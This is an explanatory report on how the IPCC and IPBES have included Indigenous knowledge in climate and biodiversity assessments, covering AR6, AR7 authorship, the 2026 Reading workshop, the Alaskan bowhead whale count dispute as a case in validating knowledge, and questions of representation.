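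*Indigenous knowledge systems* notes that Indigenous knowledge has been largely excluded from climate research in general, as well as from IPCC reports. The shortage therefore began before the IPCC chose its authors. An assessment that can cite only published work will miss whatever researchers have not studied and published. More experienced authors would have found more of the existing studies, but they could not have made up for the missing research.

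Researchers who analysed the AR5 text asked for a chapter on Indigenous Peoples or traditional knowledge in the Sixth Assessment Report (AR6), more authors with experience of the subject (especially Indigenous scholars), guidelines on using such knowledge, and a special report. The IPCC produced no such chapter, guidelines or special report in that cycle, but its treatment of Indigenous knowledge changed more in AR6 than in the whole period before.

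### The turn in AR6

The change first appeared in two special reports published in 2019. The report on the ocean and the cryosphere (the frozen parts of the Earth) was the first IPCC report to discuss explicitly what Indigenous knowledge is. It presented this knowledge as specific to its context and complementary to science, both in understanding change and in deciding how to respond. A box shared by several chapters covered Indigenous and local knowledge together with science. In the Reading talks, Harper quoted the report's line that Indigenous knowledge can inform responses to climate change "alone, or used with scientific knowledge".

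The word "alone" goes further than AR5 did. If Indigenous knowledge can guide a response by itself, a fishing community can act on its observations without a scientist confirming them first. The report itself, however, still had to follow the rule on literature and cite publications. The other 2019 report, on climate change and land, dealt more with rights than with knowledge. Its Summary for Policymakers highlighted land rights as a key climate strategy.

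The Working Group II report followed in February 2022. According to Harper, it was the first IPCC report to include Indigenous knowledge in every chapter and to name colonialism and Indigenous rights in its Summary for Policymakers. Such words are harder to get into the summary than into the chapters, because governments negotiate the summary line by line, and several of them rule countries that colonisers founded. Eight years earlier, colonial history had barely appeared even in the chapters.

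In *Climate Change Outlook Is Dire*, the Indigenous rights organisation Cultural Survival counted 2,057 mentions of Indigenous Peoples in the report's 3,675 pages. That is more than five times the AR5 figure, but the two counts used different searches, and a raw count doesn't distinguish a full discussion from one item in a list. Skea and colleagues report that citations of Indigenous content rose across all the Working Group II chapters, which offers some support for a real increase. IWGIA's *Recognising the contributions of Indigenous Peoples in global climate action?* (2022) called the report "groundbreaking", although its title left open how much recognition there had been.

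A closer analysis, published by Rosario Carmona and colleagues in *npj Climate Action* in 2023, covers all three Working Groups. Harper used it in Reading to compare the reports. According to the workshop report by Skea and colleagues, the analysis found that Working Group II accounted for most of the references to Indigenous Peoples. All three groups recognised that Indigenous Peoples are vulnerable to climate change and referred to their knowledge systems. Working Group III, which covers cutting emissions, also discussed their contributions and acknowledged their rights. But only Working Group II and the Synthesis Report, which combines the findings of the whole cycle, addressed Indigenous Peoples' demands.

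The working groups' subjects explain some of this difference. Working Group II assesses harm to particular places and how people there adapt, so local people's knowledge is directly relevant. Working Group III assesses forests and land, where Indigenous tenure affects how much carbon stays in the ground, but it also covers power stations, steel and transport. Working Group I relies on global measurements and physical models, but its subject doesn't fully explain the difference, because it also assesses sea ice, snow and rainfall, which people in many places have observed since long before instrumental records began.

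The attention to demands matters because a report can describe a people as vulnerable, and even praise their knowledge, without mentioning that they have asked for their land back. When authors include demands, readers learn what Indigenous Peoples want governments to do, as well as what is happening to them. This is difficult for the IPCC, whose reports are not supposed to recommend policies, but authors can report a demand without endorsing it.

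### The North America chapter

The best-known example from AR6 is the Working Group II chapter on North America. A team of Indigenous contributing authors from Canada, the United States and Mexico wrote its text on Indigenous Peoples and their knowledge. They worked as a group, whereas contributing authors more often work separately, each supplying a paragraph or a table to the lead author who asked for it.

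Their material was prominent in the chapter. One of the top-level sections was about Indigenous Peoples, so readers could find it in the table of contents. A box discussed "responsibility-based thinking", the idea that people have duties towards the land, the water and other living things, and how this might guide adaptation. Indigenous content also appeared throughout the rest of the chapter and in its Executive Summary, which contains the main findings that the Summary for Policymakers draws on.

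In the North America chapter, Indigenous authors chose which sources to use and interpreted them. In AR5, an author would usually summarise what an anthropologist had written about a community, so the knowledge passed through two outsiders before it reached the page. The Indigenous authors still had to follow the rule on literature, and each could speak with direct authority only about their own people, while the continent has hundreds of peoples.

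The arrangement also depended heavily on the lead authors' goodwill, because the team members were contributing authors, who have no formal say over the final text. This chapter's lead authors chose to give the team its own section and let it do the writing. Another chapter's lead authors could have cut the same text to a paragraph without breaking any rule. Harper, one of the lead authors who made that choice, knew the process well but is not a neutral judge of it. Harper told the Reading workshop that the process varied by report and by chapter.

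### Publishing the knowledge first

The North America team could write only about knowledge that had already been published. Other AR6 authors responded to this problem by getting more of it published. In 2021 the Snowchange Cooperative, a Finland-based network that works with Indigenous and local communities, published a *Compendium of Indigenous Knowledge and Local Knowledge*. Tero Mustonen of Snowchange edited it with Harper and others, several of whom were also writing the Working Group II report. It collects contributions from knowledge holders in different parts of the world, and its subtitle states the aim of including such knowledge in global reports on climate change.

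The compendium turned oral and unpublished knowledge into a document with a title, editors and a date, which IPCC authors could cite like any other grey literature. IPBES workshop reports do much the same, but IPBES organises and publishes them itself for every assessment. The compendium came from outside the IPCC, because a few people took it on, and it did not change the IPCC's rule on literature. It also raises a question of independence, since some of the same people selected the material and then assessed the evidence, although IPCC authors in every field cite their own papers.

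National reports can serve the same purpose on a larger scale. In 2024 Canada published *For Our Future: Indigenous Resilience Report* as part of its national climate assessment. Skea and colleagues describe it as the first Indigenous-led assessment of climate impacts and adaptation. It covers First Nations, Inuit and Métis, and draws on the teachings of elders and other knowledge holders. Australia, Brazil and New Zealand have also published reports centred on Indigenous knowledge. The Seventh Assessment Report (AR7) can cite all of these under the existing rule, but most of the world's Indigenous Peoples live in countries that have no comparable report.

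### Indigenous authors in AR7

AR7 began with better conditions for Indigenous knowledge than any earlier cycle. Governments agreed outlines for the three Working Group reports, and all three outlines include Indigenous knowledge, so authors in each group have a mandate to cover it and reviewers can point to the outline if they don't. According to Harper, every report has Indigenous lead authors. Working Group II also has Indigenous coordinating lead authors and an Indigenous chapter scientist, who helps a chapter team with references, graphics and checking.

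Moving from contributing author to lead author is a large step, because lead authors attend the week-long meetings where a team decides what its chapter will contain. A coordinating lead author usually also helps draft the Summary for Policymakers. In AR6, the North America team depended on others to do both.

Harper did not say how many Indigenous authors AR7 has. One recommendation from Reading was that the IPCC's support staff contact all AR7 authors and invite them to say whether they are Indigenous, which suggests that the IPCC has no complete list. AR7 has 664 authors and review editors, so an Indigenous lead author in every report could mean a few people or several dozen. Even several dozen could represent only a small share of the world's thousands of Indigenous Peoples.

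### The Reading workshop

The workshop in Reading grew out of a proposal by the IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, for a single workshop on new methods of assessment. He proposed it partly because scientific literature was growing faster than authors could read it. Some governments thought the topics too broad, and in February 2025 the Panel agreed to hold two workshops side by side instead, one on diverse knowledge systems and the other on methods such as AI and systematic review. The first was meant to cover Indigenous, local and practitioner knowledge, but Indigenous knowledge took up most of the time until the last day.

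Governments and observer organisations submitted just under 700 nominations across both workshops, and a fifth of the nominees identified themselves as Indigenous. That share is surprisingly high given that IPBES reports a shortage of Indigenous candidates, but applying for a three-day workshop is a much smaller commitment than writing a chapter for years without pay. The organisers had also explicitly invited nominations of knowledge holders and practitioners, and encouraged nominations of Indigenous representatives from all parts of the world.

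The organisers invited 51 people to the workshop on knowledge systems, and 43 came. A little over half of those selected had no previous IPCC experience, and almost two thirds came from developing countries and economies in transition. They represented five of the seven regions that the UN uses for Indigenous representation. The steering committee for the two workshops had 24 members, half from the IPCC Bureau and half from outside. Carmona, whose analysis had compared the AR6 reports, was one of the outside members.

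By the third day, participants had agreed on more than 40 recommendations, which the IPCC published in June 2026. The workshop report sorts them into five groups: how the IPCC nominates and selects experts; its internal mechanisms for engagement; how authors find and assess knowledge; training, outreach and partnerships; and the IPCC's mandate, structure and membership. They range from setting up shared folders for authors to rethinking what an assessment is.

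The recommendations on authorship would extend the North America model to all chapters. Participants wanted selection criteria to go "beyond academic criteria", and thought that contributing authors from Indigenous Peoples were the best people to write about those Peoples. They also proposed that a team of Indigenous authors from all three Working Groups go through the AR7 chapters and mark where Indigenous knowledge could improve them. The team could start immediately, since it needs only the support of the authors, the Bureau and the support staff.

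Participants also recommended that Indigenous contributing authors be able to answer reviewers' comments on their text, approve any edits to it, or both. Letting them answer comments would be a modest courtesy, but letting them approve edits would give them a power that contributing authors have never had, and would be hard to reconcile with the rest of the process. Lead authors are responsible for the chapter and may have to adjust it after governments have negotiated the summary. If a contributing author refused an edit at that stage, the lead authors would have to leave the text inconsistent with the summary, remove the text, or override the refusal, and the recommendation does not specify which.

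Participants asked the IPCC to widen its mandate beyond "scientific, economic or technical information" to include values-based, place-based and culturally relevant information. They also wanted open calls for contributions, like those of IPBES, and a running list of sources and possible contributors. Open calls would be easier to introduce because they would bring in more of the kinds of material authors can already use, whereas a wider mandate would change what counts as an assessment and would need governments' agreement.

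Participants also wanted the IPCC to find funds to compensate Indigenous lead authors and contributing authors, starting in AR7, and to pay for an in-person meeting of Indigenous authors. They asked governments to write human rights and the rights of Indigenous Peoples into the IPCC's principles, and to set up task groups on Indigenous knowledge and on local knowledge at a future session. They wanted outside evaluators to examine how the IPCC had used diverse knowledge, which would give the next cycle better evidence than the IPCC has had so far.

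The workshop's proposals are not binding. Skea and Ramón Pichs-Madruga, who chaired the workshop's subcommittee, write in the preface that the report contains "recommendations, not decisions". Authors, support staff, the Bureau or governments would have to act, depending on the proposal. The IPCC has not formally reviewed the report, and neither the Panel nor any Working Group has endorsed it. The workshop's formal mandate was to work within existing procedures, and participants were warned in the briefing that proposals at odds with the IPCC's basic way of working would "face considerable challenges".

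### What governments have done since

Governments have had little opportunity to discuss the subject since the report came out. It is unclear whether they took any position on the Reading recommendations at the Panel's October 2026 session in Addis Ababa, which Skea suspended because of the deadlock over the AR7 timeline. They could not take one when the session resumed online in December, because the agenda was limited to the AR7 work plan and the budget (Bomzan, 2026, *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*).

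The dispute over the timeline also affects Indigenous participation. Under the four options that emerged in Addis Ababa, the Working Group II report could appear as early as July 2028 or as late as April 2029. Some governments want all three reports out in 2028, in time for the UN's next review of climate action, while others object to compressing the work. Nine more months would give Indigenous authors time to form a team across the Working Groups, issue an open call and read the submissions. On the faster schedule, they would have to do all this while drafts were already going out for review.

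Money is the other obstacle. Carbon Brief reported in October that the failure to agree a budget for the rest of the cycle had left the IPCC in a "serious funding crisis". The December session dealt only with the 2027 budget. Developing-country participation already depends on a trust fund of voluntary contributions from governments and others. Compensation for Indigenous authors would be a new cost, since the IPCC doesn't pay its authors. The participants in Reading suggested approaching donors as well as member states, which would at least keep compensation from competing with travel costs for the same fund.

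A review of the IPCC's procedures may be a better opportunity to define how authors can use oral knowledge or to add a reference to Indigenous rights. Governments are supposed to review the procedures every five years, and according to the briefing a review is now due. The last major revision, in 2010–2011, followed the glacier error and dealt with quality control among other things. A new review would also reopen rules that some governments might prefer to tighten, and agreement may be slow because the Panel can't yet agree even on a publication date.

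### Individual authors or standing bodies?

Pamela McElwee, who spoke at the Reading workshop, compared the IPCC and IPBES in *A Tale of Two Panels* (*Climatic Change*, 2025). Skea and colleagues cite it for the point that the advances in AR6 came without formal guidelines on including Indigenous knowledge. IPBES has such guidelines, and its task force, support unit and liaison groups help authors follow them. IIED similarly describes the IPBES approach as institutionalised and finds that the IPCC, despite the improvements in AR6, still faces "significant barriers" to meaningful engagement.

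The difference is clearest between cycles. When the IPCC finishes an Assessment Report, its authors disperse, governments elect a new Bureau, and the support staff may move to another country, because a Working Group's co-chair traditionally hosts them. No permanent group is responsible for remembering how the North America team worked or persuading the next authors to try it. Any continuity comes from people such as Harper, who went from lead author in AR6 to vice-chair of Working Group I. At IPBES, by contrast, the same support unit can brief each new group of authors.

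One advantage of relying on individuals is that the North America authors could invite Indigenous colleagues to write without waiting for 195 governments to approve guidelines. IPBES took almost five years from its founding to adopt its Approach. Its standing bodies have not solved the shortage of Indigenous authors, while the IPCC has put Indigenous authors in charge of chapters in AR7 without comparable procedures. But a good team in one chapter does not improve the others, and authors with no interest in Indigenous knowledge can currently meet an outline's requirements with a few sentences.

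The task groups proposed in Reading would bring the IPCC closer to the IPBES model, and the IPCC has created task groups before. During AR6 it set up one to keep the data behind its figures available and traceable. According to the briefing, the group did not completely fulfil its mandate in that cycle, and AR7 is its first full test. If a task group on Indigenous knowledge took as long to become effective, it would mainly influence the Eighth Assessment Report. The participants in Reading wanted the IPCC to have a new strategy for working with Indigenous Peoples by that same report.

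## How can an assessment weigh knowledge that was never peer reviewed?

When an assessment author cites a peer-reviewed article, a few specialists have already checked its methods and judged them sound enough to publish. An elder's account of a river comes without that assurance. The elder's community may have tested it for generations, but an outsider usually can't see how. The assessment author must still decide whether to believe the account, how firmly, and what to write if journal articles contradict it.

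Researchers can weigh knowledge that was never peer reviewed in broadly three ways. They can translate it into scientific data and test it, work with its holders to produce new knowledge, or set it beside the science and judge each by its own standards. A dispute over whales off northern Alaska is a good case for comparing these approaches because later measurements showed which side was right on which points.

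### The whales under the ice

Bowhead whales winter in the Bering Sea and swim past Point Barrow, on Alaska's north coast, every spring. They follow leads, the long cracks of open water between the ice attached to the shore and the drifting pack ice. Commercial whalers cut this population from more than 10,000 to between 1,000 and 3,000, according to NOAA Fisheries' *Bowhead Whale (Balaena mysticetus)* (2024), a US government stock assessment. Iñupiat and Yupik villages, which had hunted bowheads for centuries, kept hunting them for food.

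In 1977 the International Whaling Commission, through which governments regulate whaling, removed the exemption that had allowed this hunt. Scientists at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) had reported fewer than 1,000 whales, and hunters struck 111 that year, according to the North Slope Borough's *Bowhead Migration Under the Ice*. The commission then set a 1978 quota of 12 whales landed or 18 struck.

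The population figure came from observers who stood on ridges of ice and counted whales in the lead. NOAA's *A Special Report to the International Whaling Commission* (1978) gives 762 whales for the spring of 1976 and 715 for 1977, seasons in which fog, closed leads and a lack of money cut the watches short. In 1978 the government paid for a much larger count, with two camps watching around the clock. After allowing for double counting and unwatched hours, the scientists arrived at 1,795 whales. They estimated from the second camp's records that the first had missed 20.7 per cent of the passing whales, so they divided 1,795 by 0.793 to get a best estimate of 2,264, with a range from 1,783 to 2,865.

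Whaling captains thought this was still far too low. "There are a lot of bowheads out there that the scientists aren't counting," said Harry Brower Sr., a captain from Barrow. Huntington (2000), in *Using Traditional Ecological Knowledge in Science*, explains that the whalers disputed the count's assumptions that all the whales passed within sight of the camp and that they stopped migrating when the lead closed. Hunters saw whales when they travelled over the ice with the lead closed, and when they crossed the open lead by boat to the pack ice on the far side.

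The government's scientists had tried to check the first assumption. They flew 1,230 miles over offshore leads without finding a whale, but found 161 along 1,477 miles of the nearshore lead. During 19 sessions of simultaneous counting, observers in the plane recorded 93 whales and those at the camps recorded 83.5 (an average of two counts). NOAA concluded that the observers on the ice rarely missed any, although it allowed that both methods might be "biased in the same direction". That caveat mattered because people in a plane can't see a whale under the ice any better than people standing on it.

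### Translating the knowledge into data and testing it

In *Connecting Diverse Knowledge Systems for Enhanced Ecosystem Governance*, Tengö, Brondizio and colleagues (2014) call the first method integration. A researcher records what people know, restates it as testable claims, takes measurements to test them, and keeps the claims that the measurements don't contradict. In one of their examples, researchers tested traditional fishing poisons in the laboratory to see whether they could help control invasive fish.

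Mistakes can happen before any test begins. Huntington imagines a researcher studying herring who asks where the fish enter the bay. If local people use "fish" to mean salmon, the researcher gets a sensible answer about the wrong species. A fixed list of questions can also miss relevant information. When Huntington interviewed elders about beluga whales, they began talking about beavers, which seemed unrelated until one of them explained that beavers dam the streams where salmon spawn, and belugas eat salmon.

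The whalers' claim about closed leads was easy to restate in testable form. Bowheads call as they swim, so researchers tested it with underwater microphones. *Observations on the Ice-Breaking and Ice Navigation Behavior of Migrating Bowhead Whales* (George, Clark and colleagues, 1989) reports the results. In a 31-hour sample from May 1984, when ice covered the lead, the recordings showed at least 139 whales passing, of which observers had seen three. Over four days in the spring of 1985, an estimated 665 passed and observers saw 117. The team also watched whales push up against ice as much as 18 centimetres thick until it cracked and they could breathe. Population estimates from 1977 to 1984 had assumed that no whales migrated in such conditions.

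The assumption about distance was wrong too. Observers on the ice are very unlikely to spot a whale more than four kilometres out, so Zeh and Punt (2005), in *Updated 1978-2001 abundance estimates*, estimated the population from the whales that came closer. The basic calculation divides the number of whales passing within four kilometres by the proportion of all whales that pass that close. Aerial surveys and sound recordings provide that proportion. It averaged about 0.70, so 7,000 whales within range would mean 10,000 in all. The method also estimates how many whales passed on days without a usable count, instead of assuming there were none.

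| Spring of the count | Estimated whales | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 715 | NOAA |
| 1978, as first published | 2,264 | NOAA |
| 1978, as later corrected | 4,765 | NOAA Fisheries |
| 2001 | 10,545 | Zeh and Punt |
| 2011 | 16,820 | NOAA Fisheries |
| 2019, from the ice | 14,025 | NOAA Fisheries |
| 2019, from the air | 17,175 | NOAA Fisheries |

Accounts of this case often confuse improvements in survey methods with growth in the whale population. Better methods roughly doubled the estimate for 1978, but most of the later rise is real growth, at about 3.7 per cent a year between 1978 and 2011. *What Tradition Teaches*, an article on Indigenous knowledge and wildlife science, says that hunters had put the population at 7,000, and treats a survey estimate of 8,000 in 1991 as confirming their knowledge. But at that growth rate, the corrected 1978 estimate of 4,765 whales would have risen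 to about 7,600 by 1991. The hunters' figure may still have been right, because the margin of error on the 1978 estimate extends from roughly 2,700 to 8,500. The recordings confirmed the hunters' account of how whales migrate much more clearly than their population figure.

Testing persuaded people who had no reason to trust the hunters. According to the North Slope Borough, the whaling commission agreed to the corrections, and the quota rose with the estimates. But the process was slow. Brewster (1997), an oral historian in Barrow, records that Tom Albert, a biologist who worked on the research from 1978, recalled spending "years and much money confirming, in a scientific manner," what Brower had already explained. Testing also works only for claims an instrument can check. Much of what a captain teaches a crew is about how to behave towards the whale and each other, which hydrophones can't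 test.

### Producing new knowledge together

In co-production, knowledge holders and scientists work together from the beginning to agree on the question, design the study, collect observations and interpret the results. Tengö and colleagues include validation among the shared stages, so hunters supply claims and also help decide what would make a good test of them.

The whale count moved in this direction after 1978. Whalers had formed the Alaska Eskimo Whaling Commission in 1977 in response to the ban. The commission took over the count from NOAA in 1981, and the North Slope Borough, the Iñupiat-controlled regional government, took it over in 1982, according to the borough's *Ice-Based Census*. Albert said the study's design rested "in large part" on information from Brower. Captains also advised the biologists where the ice was safe enough for a camp.

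Even the government's 1978 count relied on hunters more than the dispute over it suggests. When ice partly closed the lead near the main camp at the end of April, whalers farther south could still see open water, and the scientists used three days of their tallies to fill the gap. Those days accounted for 368 of the 1,907 whales in the scientists' total before final adjustments. The scientists trusted the hunters to count whales in open water, but their method did not incorporate the hunters' account of whales under the ice.

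Joint work can raise doubts about independence. The North Slope Borough openly describes keeping the whale quota as one of its main goals, and its own department runs the count. Outside checks help. The whaling commission's Scientific Committee reviews the estimates, university statisticians have worked on the analysis, and in 2019 an aerial survey provided a separate figure. That year's count from the ice first gave an estimate of 12,505 whales, which Givens, George and colleagues report in *Bering-Chukchi-Beaufort Seas bowhead whale (Balaena mysticetus) abundance estimate*. They had no sound recordings for that season, so they used data from earlier years to estimate the share of whales out of range. A later correction for disturbance from motor boats raised the figure to 14,025. The aerial estimate was higher, at 17,175, but the error margins overlap widely.

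Co-production is difficult for an assessment mainly because it takes time. The work on whales took most of a decade, and the IPCC and IPBES review research that others have done. Assessment authors can still write the synthesis with knowledge holders. For the IPBES nexus assessment, authors and workshop participants developed a figure together.

### Setting the evidence side by side

Tengö and colleagues proposed the multiple evidence base with assessments such as those of IPBES in mind. People within each knowledge system mainly validate their own contributions, and no system is used to judge the others. The work has three phases. People from the different systems first define the problem together. Each group then contributes what it considers sound, creating an "enriched picture" of the subject. Finally, the groups analyse the picture jointly and identify what still needs research. A later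 version, which the Stockholm Resilience Centre (2017) compares to weaving, has five tasks: mobilising knowledge, translating it so that others can understand it, negotiating over differences, synthesising, and applying the result.

Communities can test their own knowledge rigorously. Participants at a workshop in Guna Yala, Panama, listed experiments, review by recognised experts and collective cross-examination among the ways communities check what they know. A whaling captain's reading of the ice is tested in a similar way, since other captains compare it with their own and crews risk their lives on it. An assessment author can't repeat these checks but can ask about them. Huntington recommends letting the community identify its most knowledgeable people, asking each of them for further names until few new ones come up, and having groups review the results.

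Assessment authors can be more confident in a finding when Indigenous or local knowledge agrees with scientific research, especially if each reached it independently. Yupik whalers on St Lawrence Island told biologists that bowheads migrate mainly to the west of the island, and the biologists found the same through radio tracking and aerial surveys. This agreement would have been weaker evidence if the biologists had flown only where the whalers sent them.

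Knowledge systems often hold different information about the same subject and so complement each other. Hunters at Barrow described the spring migration as three "schools" of whales. Aerial photographs later showed mostly young whales in the first, middle-sized ones in the second, and mature females with their young in the third. Tengö and colleagues find that such differences are often differences of scale. Inuit knowledge of sea ice, for example, is detailed and goes back beyond living memory, while scientific records cover much larger areas over a shorter period. Assessment authors can combine the two as long as they keep track of which place and period each statement covers.

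Contradictions are harder to handle. Tengö and colleagues want authors to report them openly, because some will never be resolved and others will suggest new research. They also warn that an apparent disagreement about evidence may be a disagreement about policy. Sometimes the two sides classify the same thing differently. In May 1978 the crews at Barrow landed a fourth whale when their quota was three. Some community leaders argued that two of the whales taken were *ingutuks*, small fat whales that they did not class as bowheads. The US whaling commissioner accepted that this was "an honest dispute as to fact" but told the whalers that the government regarded every whale in the herd as a bowhead. An assessment could have described both classifications, but the quota could use only one.

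The disagreement over closed leads was factual. A 1978 assessment that used the multiple evidence base would have presented the estimate of 2,264 whales beside the captains' account of whales passing unseen, with the reasons other captains had for believing it. It would have noted that the estimate was too low if the captains were right, and that someone should find a way to detect whales under ice. Governments would have had this warning six years before the 1984 recordings. But they would still have had to set a quota, and the multiple evidence base has no rule for choosing between two incompatible answers.

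### The confidence scale and where it fits badly

Whichever method they use, authors at both bodies have to assign a level of confidence to their main findings, based on evidence and agreement. The IPCC rates evidence as limited, medium or robust according to its type, amount, quality and consistency, and rates agreement as low, medium or high. It then combines the two into five levels of confidence, from very low to very high. IPBES uses the same two dimensions but only four terms. A finding is "well established" if the evidence and agreement are both strong, "established but incomplete" if sources agree but are few, "unresolved" if there is plenty of evidence but it conflicts, and "inconclusive" if there is little evidence and little agreement.

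The IPCC generally treats evidence as more robust when several independent lines of it agree, according to its briefing for the Reading workshop. An author grading the whale count in 1978 would have found two published lines of evidence, from the camps and the aircraft, in close agreement. The finding that nearly every whale passed in view could easily have earned high confidence. But both lines depended on seeing whales, so they shared the same weakness. An author using the scale can allow for such a weakness only after noticing it, and the hunters, who were the people most likely to have pointed it out, had no account in the literature.

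One community's long record is hard to rate on the scale. Barrow's whalers have watched the same stretch of ice for centuries, but in an assessment their knowledge may appear as a single source, perhaps one report or one set of interviews. An author who counts sources will call that limited evidence. Counting every hunter as a separate source would overstate the evidence, because the hunters learned from each other and may share the same errors. It makes more sense to grade the record by how long it runs, how many people have contributed first-hand observations and how they deal with mistakes. The agreement half of the scale is less useful here because there is only one record.

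A local observation can be correct and still be weak evidence for a regional claim. A community may be entirely right that its river now freezes three weeks later than it used to, but if that were the only evidence, the statement "rivers in the region are freezing later" would deserve low confidence. Authors can avoid the low rating by naming the place in the finding and grading the narrower statement. A global summary has little room for such findings, so they tend to stay in the chapters or reappear as illustrations of a trend established by other evidence.

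The confidence scale applies only to factual claims. Many Iñupiat whalers hold that a whale gives itself to a crew that has shown it respect. Rating this belief at either low or high confidence would misunderstand it. An author can say with high confidence that whalers hold the belief and that it affects how they hunt, because those are factual claims about people. Tengö and colleagues make a similar distinction using the example of a garden. Scientists and gardeners may agree closely on how diverse its plants are but disagree completely about what its arrangement means. The two kinds of statement often come together, so an author who leaves out everything that sounds spiritual will also lose some observations.

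### Should science have the last word?

The anthropologist Paul Nadasdy made an influential case against outside validation in *The Politics of TEK* (1999), based on research with the Kluane First Nation in Canada's Yukon. He argued that when wildlife managers "integrate" traditional ecological knowledge (TEK), they take the parts that fit on a map or in a table and discard the relationships and values that gave them meaning. The managers then make the decisions, so in his view integration adds to their power even though its stated purpose is to share it. In *Bumping against the Boundary* (2017), Erik Löfmarck and Rolf Lidskog made a related criticism of IPBES, arguing that it had invited in other kinds of knowledge but left the boundary between them and science largely in place.

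The whale dispute gives this view some support. Scientists built two facts from Brower's knowledge into a formula. The burden of proof was also uneven. The hunters' claim that whales kept moving under closed ice was accepted only after recordings supported it, while the opposite assumption went into the official estimates without a comparable test. While the estimates stayed low, the villages had to live with the smaller quota.

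Those who want common tests can reply that there was only one population of whales, whatever anyone believed about it. If each side certifies its own answer, a body that has to set a quota still doesn't know which to use. Hunters had an interest in a high count, and a mistake could have been disastrous. They struck 108 whales in the spring of 1977 alone, which a population of 715 could not have survived for long. Testing also helped the hunters, because it won them a larger quota from governments that would not have accepted their word. Huntington, who is sympathetic to traditional ecological knowledge (TEK), writes, "Unquestioning acceptance of TEK is as foolish as its unquestioning rejection." He says that it is sometimes wrong, as science is, and that people should scrutinise it like any other information.

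Tengö and colleagues, who defend the multiple evidence base, accept that scientific validation can be respectful and empowering, as they think it was with the fishing poisons. But they object when one side makes it a condition for including knowledge in an assessment. They also want the checking to go both ways, so that scientists can examine what hunters report and hunters can examine the assumptions in a count, which would have helped in 1978.

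In *Dismantling the Divide Between Indigenous and Scientific Knowledge* (1995), Arun Agrawal argued that nobody has found a sound way to separate the two. The usual contrasts in subject matter, method and dependence on context all fail, because farmers experiment and scientists work in particular places with particular interests. Each category also contains great variety. It would be hard to say, for example, which parts of the 2001 whale estimate were Indigenous and which were scientific. Brower was associated with a naval research laboratory in Barrow for 25 years, and by the 1980s the count combined hunters' knowledge of ice with acoustics and statistics.

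If Agrawal is right, an assessment has no good reason to exclude hunters' knowledge as a category or to exempt it from the tests it applies to everything else. But Agrawal was not defending the way scientists usually validate such knowledge, and later criticised databases of Indigenous knowledge because their compilers extracted useful facts, tested them and generalised them while losing sight of the people who held that knowledge. Someone who accepts Agrawal's argument can still distinguish Indigenous from scientific knowledge for legal purposes, because Indigenous Peoples have rights over their knowledge under the UN Declaration whether or not philosophers can define it.

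The two sides are partly talking about different things. Nadasdy's objection is most convincing when managers decide which parts of a people's knowledge matter, or rule on beliefs and values that no measurement could settle. It is weaker against a test of whether whales swim under closed ice. Common tests seem hard to avoid for factual claims that other people will act on, provided that scientists' claims face them too and that the people who made a claim can say whether the test is fair. Until a test is available, using the multiple evidence base is better than saying nothing, because readers can then see that a serious disagreement exists.

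### The claim that Indigenous lands hold 80 per cent of biodiversity

Claims that favour Indigenous Peoples also need checking. For about two decades, UN bodies, campaigners and researchers repeated that Indigenous Peoples, some 5 per cent of humanity, look after 80 per cent of the world's biodiversity. *No basis for claim that 80% of biodiversity is found in Indigenous territories*, a 2024 comment in *Nature* by Álvaro Fernández-Llamazares and colleagues, examined the evidence for this. They found the figure in 348 documents, including 186 peer-reviewed articles, but none of the sources behind the figure supported it.

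They also explained why nobody could have calculated such a number. Biodiversity includes genes, species and ecosystems, so it has no single unit in which 80 per cent could be measured. Scientists have not yet described a large share of the world's species, let alone mapped them against the boundaries of Indigenous lands.

This claim was not Indigenous knowledge in the sense that the whalers' account was. No community could have observed it, so none could have validated it by its own methods. It spread because institutions cited one another and reviewers at scientific journals repeatedly let it through. Peer review therefore did not stop a claim that sounded right and that many readers wanted to be true. An author who traced the citations back to their origin would have found the problem, whether starting from a journal article or a campaign leaflet.

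Fernández-Llamazares and colleagues, who included Indigenous researchers, support Indigenous Peoples' role in conservation and worried that a baseless figure, once exposed, would discredit sound evidence. Better figures come from *A spatial overview of the global importance of Indigenous lands for conservation* (2018), in which Stephen Garnett and colleagues mapped the land that Indigenous Peoples manage or hold rights over. This land covered at least 38 million square kilometres, more than a quarter of the world's land surface, and overlapped with about 40 per cent of protected areas on land.

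## Who speaks for the knowledge, and who controls its use?

A hunter's accurate account of sea ice can still reach an assessment through someone who had no right to share it. Under the UN Declaration, as a report to the UN Human Rights Council notes, Indigenous Peoples have a right to take part in decisions that would affect their rights, through representatives they choose by their own procedures. By contrast, governments or accredited organisations nominate IPCC and IPBES authors, and a scientific committee selects them. An Indigenous lead author therefore serves as an expert and may have no authority to speak for anyone else.

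### When outside experts stand in for communities

IPBES distinguishes three kinds of participant. In an assessment of sea ice, they might be a hunter (a knowledge holder), an Inuit researcher who has worked with hunters in several villages (a community expert), and an anthropologist from a southern university (an outside expert). An author team that recruits only the anthropologist misses much of what the other two know, even though the anthropologist may well write the best literature review of the three.

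An assessment team that includes scholars of Indigenous knowledge but none of its holders loses a chance to catch misreadings. An IPCC reviewer quoted in *Indigenous knowledge systems* warned that very little Indigenous knowledge is in print and that authors can easily take it out of context, and said that its holders should ideally confirm the analysis. The team also has nobody who can give permission to use the knowledge. An anthropologist can't agree on a village's behalf to publish where the seals gather. The village also has no power to dismiss the anthropologist for getting something wrong.

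In IIED's *Engaging meaningfully with Indigenous Knowledges to transform IPCC assessments* (2026), Rosario Carmona and colleagues conclude that the near absence of Indigenous lead authors in the IPCC leaves key decisions on content and framing to scholars who aren't Indigenous. They interviewed only nine IPCC and IPBES authors, all of whom had experience of working with Indigenous knowledge, but the finding fits what both bodies report about their author teams.

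The hunter and the Inuit researcher can't simply replace each other either. The researcher may never have tested new ice with a harpoon. The hunter may know one stretch of coast and may not want to spend three years answering review comments. Neither can speak for the Sámi or the Quechua. Carmona and colleagues add that the few Indigenous climate scholars active in assessments are chronically overcommitted.

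An IPBES workshop held in Montreal in late 2024, for an assessment of biodiversity monitoring, shows how these roles mix. The *Report of the first Indigenous and local knowledge dialogue workshop* (Ballard, Bateman and colleagues, 2024) lists 14 participants from Indigenous Peoples and local communities. They included a lands technician from the Red River Métis government, the marine director of the organisation that represents Nunavut's Inuit, two university researchers and a staff member of the biodiversity convention's secretariat. Six of the 14 came from Canada, and four also sat on the IPBES task force that oversees this work. The technician and the marine director work for bodies that answer to their own people. It is less clear whom a university researcher speaks for, however well they know the subject.

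### How nomination by governments filters candidates

The IPCC's Bureau selects authors using a form and a two-page CV for each nominee. Even a fair selection can't include someone whom nobody nominated. The authors whom IIED interviewed said that many governments give little priority to nominating Indigenous experts for IPBES or to funding them.

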